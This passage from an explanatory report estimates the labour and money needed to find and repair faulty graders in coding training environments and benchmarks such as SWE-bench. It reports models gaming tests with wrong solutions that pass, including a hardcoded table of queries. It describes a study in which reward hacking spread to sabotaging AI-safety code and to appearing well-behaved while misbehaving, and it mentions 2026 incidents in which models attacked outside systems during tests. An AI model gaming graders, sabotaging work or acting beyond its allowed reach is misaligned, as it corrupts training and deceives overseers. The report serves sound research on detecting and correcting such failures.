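Correction can involve hundreds of fixes. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. During one training run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, an average of 2.7 per repository. This is one of the few published counts of corrections for a language model, though a fix could be anything from one changed line to a rewritten grader.

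### When exploits change other behaviour

When a model exploits a grader, the harm may go beyond a wasted task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model about ways to exploit graders, either in additional training documents or in its prompt. They trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable.

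The model learned to exploit the graders, as expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks, cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals while appearing well-behaved. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it attempted sabotage 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts restored good behaviour in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent.

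Preventing the exploits worked, as did making the safety training more varied. A third effective remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model exploited the graders in more than 99 per cent of attempts, probably because the model no longer learned to associate exploits with breaking rules.

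The researchers supplied the knowledge of exploits and picked vulnerable environments, so the study shows that this spread can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried inoculation prompting on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, in a test environment of arithmetic puzzles. The training prompt mentioned a loophole, and both models exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence about the loophole after training, the exploits nearly disappeared.

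Inoculation takes one line of text, far less work than auditing graders, but it corrects a side effect without changing the reward. When the model earns reward through a loophole, it gets no practice at the real task, so the developer still has to fix the grader to make that part of the training useful.

### The labour of checking graders

The best public figures on the work of correction come from evaluations of trained models. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug from an open-source project and runs tests on the model's fix. Laboratories train models on very similar tasks, whose tests have similar flaws. In training, those flaws would change the model itself rather than only distort its score.

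OpenAI has paid for three large reviews of such tests. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first, which reduced the original collection to 500 approved problems. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of those problems, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) covered the public part of a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Another team then repaired SWE-bench Pro and published *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026).

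| Review | Tasks | Human reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 | 93 developers, three per task | 68.3% filtered out |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% had serious faults |
| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | 731, of which a filter flagged 286 | Five engineers per flagged task | About 30% broken |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, October 2026 | 731 | 23 engineers, 404 hours | 391 repaired, 89 discarded |

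The 59.4 per cent applies only to 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose those tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Broken tests can cause such failures, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 tasks, or at least 16 per cent of the 500. Three developers had examined each of those tasks in 2024, and any one of the developers could have had a task removed.

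Some of the missed faults were easy to overlook. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the problem description. A model could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it gave the function another name. In another task, the description covers one mathematical bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

Most of the faults in these audits were tests that rejected correct work. For 9.4 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the problem engineers named most often was the opposite one, a test that accepts incomplete work. Reviews by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put this figure at 4.1 per cent. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken in all, compared with 200 in the agent reviews. The agents therefore found much of what the engineers found, but they missed a larger share of the tests that accept incomplete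 work, the faults that matter most for reward hacking.

OpenAI doesn't say how many hours its audits took. Judging by the numbers of reviewers, they involved at least 828 separate reviews for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro. If each review took half an hour, which is a guess, the two audits took about 1,130 hours, not counting the second checks and the researchers' time.

The 404 hours for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* are the most reliable labour figure available. That is 33 minutes for each of the 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes for each task that the engineers repaired or discarded. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the labour would cost about $40,000. AI agents first flagged suspicious tasks, so the hours exclude the agents' computing and probably the work of building the repair system.

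### What remains after a repair

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack the repaired collection. In 23 of 100 sampled tasks, the model wrote a wrong solution that passed the tests. Rajan counted a solution as wrong only if it failed an extra test that the correct solution passed. One wrong solution was supposed to rewrite database-style queries in general but was just a table of the 16 queries used in the tests.

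The number of faults an audit finds depends on the model attacking the tests. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found solutions that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution in 22.4 per cent of tasks, while Sonnet 5.5, facing the same tests, found them in 57.8 per cent on average. These rates are somewhat higher than we should expect in training, because the models saw part of the reference solution. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found such solutions in 32 per cent of tasks. Some of the solutions may also have been valid alternatives to the reference.

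A set of graders that passes an audit with this year's model may therefore fail one with next year's, so a developer may have to pay for a new audit with each stronger model. The clean result in *MiMo-V2.6* has the same limitation, since it shows only that one agent found no more exploits.

Language models can write the repairs, but the repairs must be run to check whether they work. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, and 61.9 per cent of the usable results were tests that rejected the correct solution. Rajan also used a second model to judge whether the repairs worked. In one version of the experiment, it classified 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one of those fixes.

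Alternating the search for exploits with repair can produce better results. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used a weaker model to find faults in graders, including those of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. According to Rajan, the repairs cut the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent. The pass rate for honest attempts stayed within about two percentage points of its earlier level, so the repairs had not simply made the tests reject more attempts of every kind.

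Rajan also examined real training data, which makes the study more relevant to rewards than the audits are. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, had fine-tuned it on solutions that passed a set of tests. Of 873 solutions Rajan could check, about 6.9 per cent were wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. The figure was 5.4 per cent for a second public training set and 2.3 per cent for a third. Checking the first set cost $45.88 in model usage fees.

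Models made all the final judgements of these training solutions, without any human labels, and the projects in the first two sets were not a random sample. Even so, the figures of 2 to 7 per cent are far below the 30 per cent of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, partly because they count only wrong solutions that tests accepted, whereas the audits mostly found correct solutions that tests rejected.

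It is also unclear how much a few wrongly rewarded solutions harm a model. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on simple Python problems in which weaker tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that such scores may miss the more serious effects, because their model's misbehaviour appeared in settings unlike the training tasks.

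### What laboratories pay

Laboratories build some training environments themselves and buy others. For Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website for agents to practise on | About $20,000 |
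| A realistic copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which says OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Two hundred would cost $4 million. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. For comparison, they give a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

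These sums mostly pay for new tasks, and no source gives a separate figure for correcting faulty ones. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of a task's quality. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for it. Managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them, according to one founder. The price of a task therefore probably includes a good deal of correction.

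Barber and Denain quote an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training. This is more than most tasks cost to buy, and it can be used to make a rough estimate of what checking is worth.

Suppose a laboratory buys 1,000 tasks and 30 per cent are broken, as in SWE-bench Pro. Training on the broken ones would use $720,000 of computing. Reviewing all 1,000 at 33 minutes each and $100 an hour would cost about $55,000, so the review would pay for itself by catching 8 per cent of the broken tasks before training. The saving is smaller if a broken task still teaches the model something, and the fault rate in purchased tasks is unknown. But the margin is so wide that careful checking looks cheap unless faults are very rare.

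### The interruptions of 2026

Correction becomes much more expensive when training has to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments and reassigned about 150 engineers. At $100 an hour, wages for 150 people working 40 hours a week come to $600,000 a week, not counting idle hardware or delayed products.

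Misspecified rewards were only part of the reason for the two pauses, which followed incidents in which the companies' models had attacked outside organisations' systems during tests. Containment and security failures also contributed to those incidents, and the companies would have had to fix them even if every reward had been correct. The cost of the pauses is therefore an upper limit on what misspecified rewards cost in those weeks, and the actual figure is probably well below it.
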